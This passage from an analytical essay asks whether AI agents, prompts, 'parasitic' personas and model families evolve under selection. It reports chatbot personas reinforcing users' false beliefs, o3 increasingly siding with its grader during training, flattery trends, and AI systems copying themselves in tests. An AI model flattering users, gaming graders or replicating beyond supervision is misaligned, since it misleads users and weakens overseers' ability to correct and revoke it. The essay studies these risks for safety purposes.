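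An agent given an exact copy of another agent's prompt may still behave differently. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents posted more after their posts received many upvotes, and their writing drifted from the personas in their descriptions. Rewards changed their behaviour without any agent leaving copies, so this was not selection among agents.

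Some prompts may spread because of their effect on users. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbot personas that share a fascination with spirals and AI consciousness. They appeared mostly in conversations with GPT-4o and became much more common from April 2025. Their users posted "seeds", prompts that bring out similar personas, and "spores", files that preserve a particular one. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. Many users also moved their personas to other companies' models.

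If Lopez is right that most of these personas reinforced their users' false beliefs, they are probably the closest real example of a selfish trait in Hendrycks's sense, since they spread their own information while harming some users. But Lopez's study was an informal reading of a large number of Reddit accounts, with no comparison group. *Persona Parasitology* notes that earlier talk of parasites had been mainly descriptive, and asks what the comparison predicts. One testable prediction is that if selection improves seeds, later seeds should work more often than the early seeds they came from.

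### Counting generations

None of these lineages comes close to the 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example of a mutation with a 3% advantage. OpenAI went from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-5.5 in 2026 in eight steps, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as the main versions in between. At that pace, 768 steps would take nearly 600 years.

With fewer generations, a trait needs a larger advantage to spread as far. The last column below shows how many copies a carrier must leave for each copy a non-carrier leaves, if the trait is to spread from one carrier in 100,000 to 99,999 in 100,000.

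| Lineage | Generations | Copies needed per rival copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-5.5 | 8 | 17.8 |
| Web-design skill | 12 | 6.8 |
| Longest lines on Hugging Face | nearly 40 | 1.8 |

Counting minor releases would raise the GPT figure, but even 16 steps would require an advantage of more than fourfold. It is also unclear whether each GPT descends from the one before, since a developer can train new weights from scratch and reuse only data and methods. In that case, the designers' knowledge connects the generations.

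But turnover is fast. By late January 2026 the vast majority of ChatGPT use had moved to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March. So nearly all the running copies in ChatGPT can change within months. Weight files last longer, because people can keep old versions, but attention still shifts to new ones. Cumulative downloads in Lambert and Brand's data rose from 339 million to 2.04 billion in the year to March 2026, so about five-sixths of them took place in that year.

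### Whether selfish traits are becoming more common

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These results can reveal a trend in deception or flattery only if developers run the same tests on successive releases and the models behave in tests as they do in use. Even if the rate fell, the pressure towards selfishness could remain, because developers' corrections can outweigh selection, as in the earlier example of corrected programs. A developer could separate the two effects by publishing the rate for each release before and after safety training. If the rate before training rose from release to release while the rate after training stayed flat, the pressure would be growing and the corrections would be keeping up.

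Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly tended to side with the grader over one training run. This gives some indication of the first figure within that run, but not across the models that companies release.

Developers can change a trait quickly, and customers can pressure them to change it back, as happened with ChatGPT's agreeableness. Users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI then made GPT-5's successors warmer. If a developer controls every running copy, a new release can reverse an unwanted trait in almost all of them at once. It doesn't change weights that people have already downloaded or prompts they have copied.

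The evidence from skills is mixed. Seddik flagged skills that include executable programs, approve tool use in advance or tell an agent to do something risky. These reached 29% of repositories, compared with the 41% that chance would predict. Yet modified copies of skills gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. Their owners' edits added and removed such abilities about equally often, so the increase came from people replacing one version of a skill with another. Selection for more powerful versions would produce this pattern, although the ability to run commands is often useful and need not harm anyone.

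This suggests that unwanted traits will be hardest to remove where people copy files and prompts that no developer can withdraw. It does not establish that AI systems in general are becoming more selfish.

### Five questions about agent systems

Rana and Singh propose looking beyond a model's abilities to the whole system around it, and asking whether that system could become a lineage. They list five properties, which ordinary coding agents have to different degrees:

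- **Autonomous replication or the creation of new instances.** AI systems have copied themselves in tests, as Müller and colleagues point out. In ordinary use, people or the software they set up start new agents.
- **Heritable persistence.** Skills, saved memories and adapters can outlast a single session, and people can hand them on to other agents.
- **Variation.** People and language models rewrite prompts and tools. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.
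- **Selection pressure.** Test scores, sales and popularity all affect which agents people keep.
- **Access to the environment.** A coding agent can often run commands and use the internet with its user's permissions.

Coding agents meet four of the five conditions. They lack autonomous replication, since people still do most of the copying. An agent that revises itself in a continuous run also falls short, because it can change without producing offspring. Autonomous replication is therefore the condition to watch most closely.

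Rana and Singh want regulators to base release decisions on explicit thresholds. They propose forbidding agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and requiring that people be able to revoke each variant. They would also require developers to record where prompts, memories and adapters came from. Current practice is far from that. Skills on GitHub, for example, have no central registry, and nobody can be sure where most copies originated.

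Most of these thresholds are prohibitions, so they do not measure how close a permitted system is to sustaining itself. The average number of successors a copy leaves without human help would be a useful measure, because a lineage eventually dies out if that number stays below one.

Yudkowsky's conditions also cover copying with human help, so systems can get higher grades on his list than on Rana and Singh's. The grades below are judgements based on the evidence in this section.

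| Yudkowsky's condition | Running copy | File of weights | Model family | Prompts, memories and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replication | Weak: starts from a file, not from another copy | Strong | Partial: grows through new releases and derivatives | Strong |
| 2. Substantial variation | Weak: copies share the same weights | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| 3. Substantial differences in reproduction | Weak: people choose the model, not the copy | Strong | Strong | Strong |
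| 4. Lasting link between traits and reproduction | Weak | Partial: performance helps, but so do size and licence | Partial: one success may not carry over to the next release | Weak: many skills spread with their catalogues |
| 5. Accurate, long-range inheritance | Weak: what a copy learns is usually lost | Strong for exact copies, partial for modified ones | Partial: designers decide what to keep | Partial: text copies exactly, behaviour does not |
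| 6. Frequent replacement by newcomers | Strong: often within months | Partial: old files remain available | Partial: new releases are frequent, new families less so | Strong: most skills are less than a year old |
| 7. Many iterations | Weak | Weak: nearly 40 at most | Weak: eight main steps for GPT | Weak: 12 for one widely copied skill |
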